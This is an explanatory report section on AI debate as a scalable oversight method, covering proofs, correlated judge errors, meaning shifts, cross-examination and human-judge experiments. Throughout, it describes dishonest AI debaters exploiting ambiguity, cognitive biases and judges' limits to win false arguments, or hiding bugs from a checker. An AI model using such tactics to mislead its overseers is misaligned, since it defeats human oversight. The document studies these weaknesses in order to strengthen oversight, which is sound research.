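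Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols assume one person can give a clear and correct answer to each subtask, although experts may disagree about, for instance, how relevant an experiment is. They also argue that the protocols have no satisfactory way to combine probability estimates whose errors are correlated. Debate, for example, only has to combine subclaims that form a deductive argument, which is simple.

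The second criticism applies less clearly to prover-estimator debate, because Bob's probabilities can represent the possibility that ten papers fail together. But the protocol needs stable arguments because Alice bets on only one subclaim at a time, so Bob could be right about each subclaim and wrong about how they are related.

In the earlier example of 66 papers with a 5% error rate, the worst arrangement of errors overturned the majority about 19% of the time, while independent errors almost never did. A protocol that makes no assumptions about correlation can therefore guarantee only a failure rate of at most about 19%, which is far too high for a decision about releasing a dangerous system. A better guarantee requires evidence about how the errors are related.

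Zhang and colleagues' framework for reviewing one model's answer faces the same problem. If a false belief makes a reviewer fail one check, it will probably make the reviewer fail related checks too. The minimum reliability that the framework assumes for each check could then be close to zero, and more checks would add little.

One partial solution is to track where evidence comes from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) compares two ways of combining 16 reports. When all 16 came from one original source, a method that treated them as independent produced ranges that contained the true value only 40% of the time. A method that accounted for the shared source raised this to 86%. When all 16 reports had separate sources, assuming independence was no longer a disadvantage. Tracking sources requires accurate records, which would not by themselves reveal a false theory shared by studies that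 used different data.

Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on one another. These could represent a shared theory explicitly, but only if someone had noticed it. They also propose testing new protocols on tasks that only experts can judge, using evidence with complicated correlations. Experts would supply the correct answers, and researchers could measure whether a protocol helps non-experts reach them.

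Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. People could examine these more carefully, and there would be fewer correlations to work out. The condensed set would be scored by how well a separate agent can use it to predict the conclusions of the original research. If the original papers all relied on a false theory, a condensed set that reproduced their mistaken conclusions would still score well.

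## Claims with vague or shifting meaning

People can make systematic errors only about questions that have a right answer, and many ordinary questions have none until someone settles what the words mean. The proofs leave no room for this. Irving and colleagues represent the judge as a program that takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false, and Li and colleagues give every subclaim a fixed value of 0 or 1. Sentences in natural language can lack such a value for different reasons:

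- A vague claim has borderline cases. Two reviewers who agree on every detail of a study may still disagree about whether it has a "clear methodological flaw".
- An ambiguous claim has separate readings. "There are two primes between 5 and 10" is true if the range includes 5 and false if it does not.
- The truth of a context-dependent claim changes with the circumstances. "The library is up to date" may be true on the test server and false in production.

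Adding the missing context to a question fixes context dependence, and asking the speaker what they meant can resolve an ambiguity. Neither fixes vagueness, because the speaker may have no sharper meaning in mind.

### How a shift in meaning wins

Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. She can add these counts only if the two ranges do not overlap.

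| Subclaim | If ranges include both ends | If ranges exclude the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| Three primes lie between 0 and 5 | True (2, 3, 5) | True (2, 3, 5) |
| Two primes lie between 5 and 10 | True (5, 7) | False (only 7) |
| The ranges do not overlap | False (both contain 5) | True |

On each reading, one of the subclaims is false, so the argument fails. But Bob has to pick a subclaim to challenge, and Alice can choose the reading afterward. If he challenges the second count, she says the range includes 5, and if he challenges the overlap, she says it does not. The person at the leaf sees only the challenged subclaim, hears a reasonable interpretation of it and agrees with her.

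This breaks a specific step in the proofs. Li and colleagues require that correct answers to the subclaims always produce the correct answer to the main claim. Write L(x) for the correct answer to claim x, y₁ to y_q for its subclaims, z₁ to z_q for Alice's answers to them, and M_D for the agreed rule that combines the answers. The condition is then

M_D(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i.

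A comment on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states a similar condition, that human judges must never accept an incorrect answer when they have correct answers to the subquestions.

The proof uses the contrapositive of this condition. If Alice's main answer is wrong, at least one of her answers to the subclaims must be wrong too, which gives Bob an error to find. An ambiguous word replaces L with two functions, L₁ and L₂, one for each reading. The contrapositive still holds if everyone uses the same function throughout. But if people use L₁ for one subclaim and L₂ for another, each of Alice's answers can be correct on the reading people apply to it. Bob's chance of exposing her can then fall to zero, and repeating the debate does not help.

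The judge does not have to understand the words as long as their meaning stays fixed. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of mathematics. Suppose the debaters agree that a certain free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A person who knows none of these terms can still work out that the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues ask whether people are good at such checks and worry that human reasoning often relies on concepts that nobody can formalize in this way.

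### Ambiguity in the physics debates

In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, ambiguity became a serious problem once the rules made debaters commit to explicit claims and continue the debate on one of them. Debaters had about 250 characters to describe concepts the judge did not know, and seemingly simple phrases had several reasonable readings.

One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" could cover the ice and the air or only the ice, and it could mean the volume below the waterline or the water that the ice's weight displaces. A dishonest debater argued that the displacement would increase when the air escaped, so water would spill over the edge. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but water spills over only if the total displacement increases, which it does not. The debater meant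 only the ice when defending the increase, and the ice and air together when defending the spill.

The judge couldn't rule against every debater who made ambiguous statements, because honest debaters made them too. An honest debater could point out that an opponent had switched meanings, but this took up much of the judge's limited attention and did not work reliably.

Barnes and Christiano tried several rules:

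- The judge decides which answer is better, not whether a claim is true. "The king of France is bald" is hard to call true or false because France has no king, but a debater who points this out has given the better answer.
- Each round includes an extra question about which main answer is better, given the answers to the subquestions. An honest debater can use it to attack a misleading inference even if every subclaim is true.
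- A person called the question-definer explains what the original question means, without seeing the debate.
- Debaters can cross-examine saved copies of each other.

Cross-examination deals with the switch most directly. Bob asks Alice's saved copy whether "displacement" includes the air, and the copy has to answer without knowing which subclaim he will challenge. If it says the word covers only the ice, Bob challenges the step from the increase to the spill, and if it says the word includes the air, he challenges the increase. If different copies give different answers, he can quote the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time on it only when a debater quotes it.

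The same method works for objects that are too large to describe in full. Suppose Alice claims that a very long computation passes from state X through state Y to state Z, but she can give only a short description of each state. Many states may fit her description of Y. Some could follow from X and others could lead to Z, even if no single state does both, so Bob does not know which half to challenge. By asking copies of Alice about individual bits of Y, he can commit her to one state without anyone writing it out. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

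This result leaves open whether cross-examination stops every kind of evasion. A copy of Alice may refuse to accept either reading, and the researchers could only hope that Bob would then rephrase his question or convince the judge that she was being evasive. They also suspected that the game might have no equilibrium, because a debater has a reason to be unpredictable to its opponent while coordinating with its own copies. This could make training unstable.

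Vagueness causes a different problem, because even copies of an honest debater may disagree about a borderline case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version of cross-examination that erases the opponent's memory of the debate and asks it to commit to "true" or "false". Suppose an honest debater would call "viruses are alive" true 60% of the time. Two independent copies would contradict each other 48% of the time. A judge who treats every contradiction as a sign of dishonesty would often punish an honest debater.

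The researchers found cross-examination promising in several examples but did not measure its effect. UK AISI notes that more recent human debate experiments have not used it, and asks whether the benefit can be replicated. People can't save copies of themselves to be questioned later, so the original experiments needed substitutes for cross-examination. One was to return to an earlier point in the debate whenever a debater gave an unexpected answer about what a term meant. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could have kept asking to go back.

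### Replacing truth with agreement

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice can predict what fraction of people would agree with a claim instead of saying whether it is true. In the caffeine example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, she predicts what fraction of people would call a study's flaw "clear". That fraction has a definite value even in a borderline case, so the protocol doesn't have to establish whether the flaw is clear.

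This fraction does not show why people disagree. If 75% see a clear flaw, the other 25% may have missed it or may consider it minor. More time or expertise would help in the first case but might make no difference in the second.

The protocol also needs the debaters and the poll to use exactly the same words. Under its formulas, when K (the measure of how strongly the result depends on human answers) is 1, Alice loses if her estimate differs from the poll result by 1/600 (about 0.17 percentage points) or more. Changing "clear flaw" to "serious flaw" could easily shift people's answers by more than that.

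Finally, the protocol turns each borderline judgment into a random yes or no. Suppose two studies have the same flaw, and 75% of people would call the flaw clear in each. A sensible reviewer would exclude both studies or neither. If the protocol draws the two answers independently, it treats the studies differently 37.5% of the time. Including the first decision in the second question would avoid this, but whoever writes the review instructions has to anticipate the problem.

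Debaters can also state their own confidence. Irving and colleagues suggest this for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstates it. Barnes and Christiano found that debaters would then be rewarded for exaggerating if the judge only picked a winner. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, the judge prefers the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore switched to a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score to the most accurate probabilities. But a scoring rule needs an outcome to compare the probabilities with. For a borderline claim, the only outcome available may be a person's judgment, in which case the debaters are again predicting agreement.

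### Verdicts of "unclear"

Another option is to let the judge say that a question has no clear answer. Irving and colleagues would reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In their holiday example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nothing is certain. Developers would notice debaters admitting ignorance too often but might not notice them admitting it too rarely.

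The rules must also specify what each debater receives for an unclear verdict. If it counts as half a win, a dishonest Alice who expects to lose can improve her result by making her claims vague. If only Alice loses, Bob has a reason to make clear claims look unclear. If both lose, honest criticism becomes risky. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes an example by Vojtech Kovarik in which a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but does better to stay silent if confusion makes both sides lose.

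Unclear verdicts also accumulate as errors do. If a conclusion requires all ten of its subclaims to be true and none is false, a single unclear one makes the conclusion unclear. A majority vote can still give a clear result when many subclaims are unclear.

### Rejecting arguments that are hard to check

Li and colleagues let the agreed rule reject a split that people cannot easily verify, in which case Alice loses immediately. This is a good point to check for shifts in meaning because all the subclaims are visible together. For example, "two primes lie between 5 and 10" gives no reason to object on its own, but someone who sees both ranges may notice that 5 could fall in each.

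If vague claims are rejected, Alice can lose with a correct answer. For instance, whether a contract is fair may depend on whether its deadlines are "reasonable", and she may have no argument that avoids such words. Rejection also works only if someone notices the problem. "The iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over" looks like a valid inference until someone asks what the displacement includes.

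Alice could instead be required to add a subclaim that each important term keeps the same meaning throughout the argument, which Bob could then challenge. If the whole argument depends on this subclaim, it adds 1 to ρ, like the subclaim in the earlier example that Alice had read the question correctly. But the person judging it has to see every place where the term appears, and the protocol normally avoids showing anyone that much of the argument.

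### Combining degrees of agreement

If subclaims have degrees of agreement instead of truth values, the protocol needs a way to combine them at the next level, and the degrees alone don't determine the result. If 90% of people accept each of ten subclaims, the share who accept all ten could be anything from 90%, if the same people object every time, to zero, if a different 10% object to each subclaim.

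A majority vote on each subclaim doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose a code change is ready only if its documentation and its tests are both adequate, and three reviewers have different standards for "adequate". The first accepts both, the second accepts only the documentation, and the third accepts only the tests. The documentation and the tests each have majority approval, but only the first reviewer thinks the change is ready. Li and colleagues' condition fails here if the majority defines correctness at every level, even though each reviewer uses "adequate" consistently.

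Doubly-efficient debate avoids the contradiction by defining the correct answer as whatever its computation M outputs. If M queries one randomly chosen reviewer about the documentation and another about the tests, it approves the change with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%, although only 33% of the reviewers would approve it. M may be a reasonable procedure, but its output does not measure how many people agree with the conclusion.

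### Who fixes the definitions

A shared definition would prevent the reviewers' disagreement, but someone has to choose it. Barnes and Christiano gave this job to a question-definer who knew about as much physics as the judges. The question-definer could read other problems from the same set to learn which assumptions were normal, but did not see the answer to the problem under debate. This arrangement suits textbook problems, which have an intended meaning. If the question is whether a plan is "safe", the definition may largely decide the answer, which would give the question-definer a lot of power over the result.

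Cross-examination lets debaters define their own terms and tests only whether they use those terms consistently. Alice could define a "reliable" program as one that has passed its tests, use the word this way throughout and win. The users might then take "reliable" in its ordinary sense and stop monitoring the program. Bob would have to argue that her definition does not match the original question, and someone independent of both debaters would have to decide whether he is right.

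Some vague terms can be dropped. Biologists can explain how viruses reproduce without deciding whether they are alive. Dropping the term helps less when a person has to choose between two actions, because the choice remains even if everyone agrees that "right" is too vague to settle it.

### What stability can and cannot absorb

Li and colleagues write that people should be suspicious of an argument that both relies on fuzzy human judgments at every step and is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence. Their limit on ρ rules out such arguments, so it offers some protection against vagueness. For example, if ten of the 66 papers that Alice counts are borderline, the other 56 are still a majority of the 99.

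The limit does not protect against a change in the meaning of a word that all the subclaims share. Suppose each of the 66 papers "supports" a statistical assumption only in the sense that it uses the assumption without objecting to it. Alice then concludes that the assumption is justified, which would require the papers to provide evidence for it. However many papers Bob checks, he will find that Alice described each one correctly. ρ is still about 4, because it measures how errors in the answers affect the conclusion, and here the error is in the rule that connects the answers to the conclusion.

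## Testing whether human judges meet the assumptions

Four measurable quantities would show how closely real judges match the human oracle, H, that the proofs assume.

| Quantity | What depends on it | Closest data on people |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf accuracy: how often people accept true leaf claims and reject false ones | Completeness and soundness | Verdicts on whole debates |
| Error rate on the induced distribution: how often people are wrong about the questions that trained debaters send them | Irving's limit ε on human error | None |
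| Error correlation: how often errors coincide between judges and between questions | Whether second opinions and extra evidence help | Indirect signs in one study of AI-assisted research |
| Sensitivity to presentation: how much answers change when the facts stay the same | Whether an answer depends only on the question | One experiment on whole debates |

Experiments have come close to directly measuring only judges' sensitivity to presentation. Most test the broader question of whether people reach the right verdict after reading a debate.

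### Debates about a hidden text

In two early papers, both from 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested debates about hard reading-comprehension questions and found that people were no more accurate with one or two turns of argument than with none.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tried longer debates and hid the text from the judge. Their 19 participants, mostly members of a university debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software marked each quote as genuine. The judge decided when to stop and received a small penalty for each extra round.

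The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, with no detectable difference.

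*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) also hid the text but used language models as debaters. It found that debate helped human judges substantially, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

Hiding the text may make debate look more effective than it would be in other settings. A judge who knows nothing about a story has no mistaken belief to give up, so almost any accurate information helps. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The debaters' only advantage was also that they had read the story and the judge had not. If a judge instead cannot follow an argument in physics, quoting more of the textbook may not help.

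The marked quotes matter most for the theory. In a recursive debate, a person has to answer the leaf question and may get it wrong. In this experiment, software checked whether the story contained the quoted words, and it was always right. The software therefore provided part of the reliability that the theorems require from human judges.

Judges still reached the wrong verdict in human debates, though only about 25 times. Michael and colleagues examined these mistakes and often found several causes for one. In 46% of them the honest debater failed to use important evidence, in 38% the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round. Protocols that show a person only one leaf question would avoid some of these errors, because that person does not have to follow an exchange or decide when to end it.

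### Debates about what people already believe

Carro and colleagues hid nothing from the judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of opposing claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose the claim they believed, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Five experiments produced 507 human decisions.

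Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Consultancy did not change accuracy significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Another group read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. This group was right 58.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), which could be due to chance.

The gain of 16 percentage points is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below 50%. If everyone had ignored the debate and flipped a coin, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. The final accuracy is also low by the standards of debate theory. If people judged leaf questions correctly only 57.6% of the time, a protocol would need a majority vote of about 115 independent judges to reach 95% accuracy. A leaf question should be easier to judge than a whole debate, but this experiment did not measure how much easier.

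In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues also took account of judges' prior beliefs, in their case about COVID-19's origin, vaccines and masks. Carro and colleagues found larger gains, though their judges started from lower accuracy. They wrote their own claims and did not have domain experts check them, so some answers they scored as correct may be disputable.

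### How much presentation matters

Liu and colleagues came close to testing whether people's answers depend only on the question, as the oracle model assumes, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side's arguments used a style designed to exploit a bias:

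- anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first information received;
- verbosity, which is mistaking length for quality;
- overlooking logical fallacies;
- trusting technical jargon.

Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The manipulations shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was statistically significant.

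The size of the shift depends on how Liu and colleagues chose the debates. They tested each manipulated debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge changed its verdict toward the manipulated side and none changed the other way. The result therefore covers only manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge. An average manipulation might affect people less, but debaters trained against human judges might learn manipulations more effective than the ones selected.

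The opponent also had no chance to respond to the manipulation, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's turns. In a real debate, Bob could point out that Alice's long speech adds nothing or that her reasoning is circular. The experiment shows that people are sensitive to presentation, but it doesn't show that debate fails to correct for this.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, each story used only one order, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The mysteries in which the accuser spoke second may have been harder.

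The average of these two figures is about 52%, so the judges were close to guessing, and undecided people are easy to sway. The study's statistical model measures effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two verdicts' chances. If the effect on that scale is the same for easier questions, a manipulation that moves an even chance to 59% would lower accuracy only to 98.6% on questions that judges otherwise get right 99% of the time, though this would raise the error rate by about 40%.

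Two other findings suggest ways to help judges. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to call an argument biased once they have rejected it. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A leaf question might help in a similar way, since it directs the judge to one piece of evidence, but this correlation does not establish that.

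More persuasive AI debaters might exploit these weaknesses in judges better. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, partly because it was bad at deceiving them. Developers cannot count on newer models being equally bad at deception.

But in a judged debate, both debaters would be equally skilled at persuasion, so the outcome depends on whether that skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest one. Khan and colleagues' result suggests that it does when the text is hidden from the judge, but researchers would have to test this again on questions where judges start with mistaken beliefs.

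### Sandwiching and the missing answer key

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to test oversight before AI systems surpass every expert. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get correct answers from the model without expert help, and experts grade the results.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an encouraging result from such a test, in which people who could chat with a model answered hard questions more accurately than either people or the model alone.

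*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Hard questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this explanation.

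This strategy can raise accuracy without any oversight. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and a person knows 40% of the answers, including 40% of those the model gets wrong. Together they reach 85%, even if the person never spots a flaw in the model's reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, and half of them also read an AI-written argument for each possible answer. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who didn't read the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who read them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model.

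In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Both groups would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer.

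Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions about its wrong answers would have helped a non-expert find the truth.

These experiments tested much simpler methods than debate, where Bob is responsible for finding contradictory evidence. But a person researching a leaf question alone could make the same mistake, especially if Alice chose the sources.

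Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing oversight methods with open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it considers best. In ordinary consultancy, the model is assigned a side, so a judge who always trusts it is right only half the time, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a frontier model in which any method had beaten open consultancy. Carro and colleagues' experiment does not show this either, since they told the consultant which side to take.

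Sandwiching works only when experts can grade the answers, so for harder questions researchers would have to assume that results from easier ones apply. Even where experts exist, the answer key may contain errors. Debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment rated about 10% of the questions as completely arguable, so the researchers estimated that even ideal judges would score only 92.5%. Researchers using a key like that could not tell whether people get 1% or 5% of leaf questions wrong.

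The judges in that experiment could also try to guess which answer the question's author had in mind, whereas a real user's question has no answer chosen in advance.

### From verdicts to leaf questions

Researchers mostly test whole debates because these are easier to score. Scoring a verdict requires one correct answer per debate, whereas scoring leaf accuracy requires an expert to label many claims. Free-form debates have no leaf questions, because the judge reads the whole exchange. Recursive protocols have them, but UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of open research problems, notes that nobody has tested prover-estimator debate empirically and suggests trying it with human participants.

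Verdicts alone give little information about whether the theory's assumptions hold. A wrong verdict could result from a confusing exchange, a weak honest debater or an error about a simple fact. Judges can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers should check whether judges identify the real flaw, because a judge who relies on some other cue may fail on harder questions.

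Their datasets would make it easier to test whether human judges meet these assumptions. Experts labelled individual sentences in AI-written answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, including over 2,000 sentences about surgery. Another dataset contains arguments that pair a correct verdict on a program with a wrong description of its errors. A judge who accepts such an argument reaches the right verdict without understanding the problem.

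*FindTheFlaws* used these datasets mainly to test AI models, but researchers could also use the labels to measure human leaf accuracy. They would have to turn many of the sentences into self-contained questions, because these make sense only in the context of the full answer. The evaluation also leaves out sentences on which most experts did not agree on a label. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a dishonest Alice might look for these disputed claims.

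### Distinguishing judgment from willingness to believe

Overall accuracy combines two kinds of error. Accepting a false leaf claim weakens soundness, while rejecting a true one weakens completeness. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can describe both.

The standard model assumes that each claim gives the judge an impression of how plausible it is. These impressions vary around a higher average for true claims than for false ones, and the judge accepts any claim whose plausibility exceeds some threshold. If H is the share of true claims the judge accepts (not the human oracle here) and F is the share of false claims, then

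d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the judge can tell true claims from false ones. The bias c is negative for a judge who accepts claims too readily and positive for one who is too suspicious.

In Michael and colleagues' data on consultancy, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so by a rough calculation, judges accepted honest consultants' answers about 88% of the time.

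| Consultant | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 88% | 40% | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Judges were worse at telling when human consultants were lying and more willing to believe them. A warning or a checklist might change only their willingness to believe. If judges had no bias toward believing consultants but were no better at detecting lies, they would accept 24% of the human consultants' wrong answers instead of 40%. They would also accept 76% of the right answers instead of 88%, so overall accuracy would rise by only two points.

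The same approach can test whether confidence is informative. Psychologists use a related measure, meta-d′, to describe how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from wrong ones. Existing data suggest that judges' confidence is somewhat informative but too high. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' debate and group discussion experiments, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Such overconfidence is a problem for long, fragile arguments like those in Barnes's experiments, where the judge often needed to be 99% sure.

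Signal detection theory is limited here because it treats the mix of claims as given, while debaters choose their claims. A judge could have a d′ of 3 on ordinary code-review questions, but a trained Alice could find the few false claims that look more plausible than most true ones. On those questions d′ could be negative, and changing the judge's threshold would not make it positive.

### Errors that judges share

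Measuring correlated errors requires several people to answer each question and each person to answer several questions. Carro and colleagues had each participant judge a single debate, which prevented one debate from influencing the next. But with one answer per person, we cannot tell whether someone who is wrong about one question is likely to be wrong about a related one.

They did combine different people's answers. Majority votes after the debate were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. If three independent judges are each right 61% of the time, their majority should be right about 67% of the time. The votes fell slightly short of that, but the difference is too small to show that the judges shared errors.

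Recchia and colleagues' experiment with 48 questions has a more suitable design. Using a statistical model, they estimate that the probability people gave to the correct answer varied with a standard deviation, in log-odds, of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people. The probability therefore depended much more on the question than on the person, as one would expect if people tend to be wrong about the same questions. Part of the reason may be that everyone saw the same GPT-4 answers. A debate could have the same effect if every judge reads the same argument.

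Even moderate correlation greatly reduces the value of extra judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation r, their average vote is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With r = 0.3, 99 judges are worth about three. For AI judges, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations as high as 0.97 within juries made up of the same model. Nobody has published a comparable figure for people answering leaf questions.

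This gap also matters for the proposal in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* to have juries decide debates. Voudouris, who makes the proposal, warns that juries can amplify biases their members share, so a jury should consist of people who make different mistakes. Researchers can choose such people only if they measure those mistakes first.

### An experiment on leaf questions

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, called for experiments that imitate planned AI training methods but use only people. AI systems can now write the debates, as they did for Carro and colleagues and for Liu and colleagues, so more of the human effort can go into judging. An experiment that tests the theory more directly could work as follows:

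1. Researchers choose questions with answers that experts can establish, such as whether a program contains a particular bug. They also include some questions whose answers will become clear only later.
2. AI debaters use a recursive protocol such as Li and colleagues', with an agreed rule for combining subclaims. Alice defends the correct answer in half of the debates and a wrong one in the rest.
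3. Alice practises against human judges and learns which leaf questions win. Researchers collect leaf questions from before and after this practice, along with ordinary questions from the same field.
4. Several people answer each leaf question, and each person answers questions on several topics. At random, they see Alice's wording or a neutral version, with or without the argument that led to it.
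5. Experts who do not know which side benefits label the same questions. They record disagreement instead of discarding the disputed ones.

Comparing people's answers to ordinary questions with their answers to those collected after practice would measure how much worse they do on the induced distribution. The different wordings would show how much presentation affects people's answers, and the overlapping answers would show how errors are correlated. Researchers could also add variations from UK AISI's list, such as giving people more time, letting them question the model or giving more weight to confident answers.

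The results would then predict how often whole debates should catch a wrong answer. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching one if people never make mistakes. If people accept 20% of the false leaf claims that reach them in debates, the guarantee falls to 1 in 80. If Alice has learned to find false claims that people accept 90% of the time, it falls to 1 in 640. If debates caught wrong answers less often than predicted, that would suggest a problem elsewhere. For example, Bob might be unable to choose subclaims with the right probabilities, or the rule for combining subclaims might be wrong.

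Such an experiment would have to be larger than most existing studies. Researchers would need about 770 independent answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%. If five people answered each question and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would need about 1,700 answers of each kind, spread over 340 questions. The expert labels would probably cost more than the answers, since leaf questions should take much less time to answer than whole debates.

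The leaf questions change as debaters learn, so developers would have to repeat the measurement during training, using questions from the debaters they intend to rely on.

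## What near-optimal play guarantees

Even with perfect judges and perfectly clear questions, the theorems mostly describe optimal debaters, and trained systems will only approximate optimal play. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss arguments but would not deliberately mislead the judge, though they called this "far from a solid argument". They also expected the outcome to depend on the judge's instructions, especially on how the judge weighs making a better argument against exposing a flaw.

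### Three ways to define a solution

Suppose Alice submits a code change and Bob has time for one check. Alice can submit sound code, or she can hide a bug in the new function or in the library call. The table shows invented payoffs for Alice, and Bob receives the negative of each.

| Alice's choice | Bob checks the function | Bob checks the library call |
|---|---|---|
| Sound code | 0.6 | 0.6 |
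| Bug in the function | 0 | 1 |
| Bug in the library call | 1 | 0 |

A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. Alice has none here because her best move depends on what Bob checks. If he checks the library call, she does best by hiding a bug in the function. If writing sound code always gave her a payoff of 1, it would be a dominant strategy, because no payoff is higher.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and the other makes the best possible reply. If Alice commits first, Bob checks the right place and either bug earns her 0, so she submits sound code. Choosing the bug by coin toss would not help her, because she would average 0.5 even if Bob knew only the odds.

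In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. Suppose Alice always hides a bug, tossing a coin to choose where, and Bob tosses a coin to choose where to look. Alice averages 0.5 and could gain 0.1 by switching to sound code, while Bob cannot gain anything by switching. This is an approximate equilibrium for ε = 0.1, even though Alice never submits sound code.

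Buhl and colleagues apply the idea of near-optimal play to policies, which determine how a debater plays every debate. Here ε measures how much a debater could gain on average over all questions, so a near-optimal debater can still play badly on a few questions.

### How the two protocols compare

Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg guarantee in which Alice commits to her strategy first. For every dishonest Alice, some Bob keeps her reward low. The proof constructs this Bob by repeatedly playing that particular Alice against herself, so he may do badly against a different Alice.

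The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which the Stackelberg equilibria of a zero-sum game are also saddle points, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their result only when Alice moves first. They therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against a reply close to his best. If Bob lags behind, training rewards Alice for lies he has not yet learned to handle.

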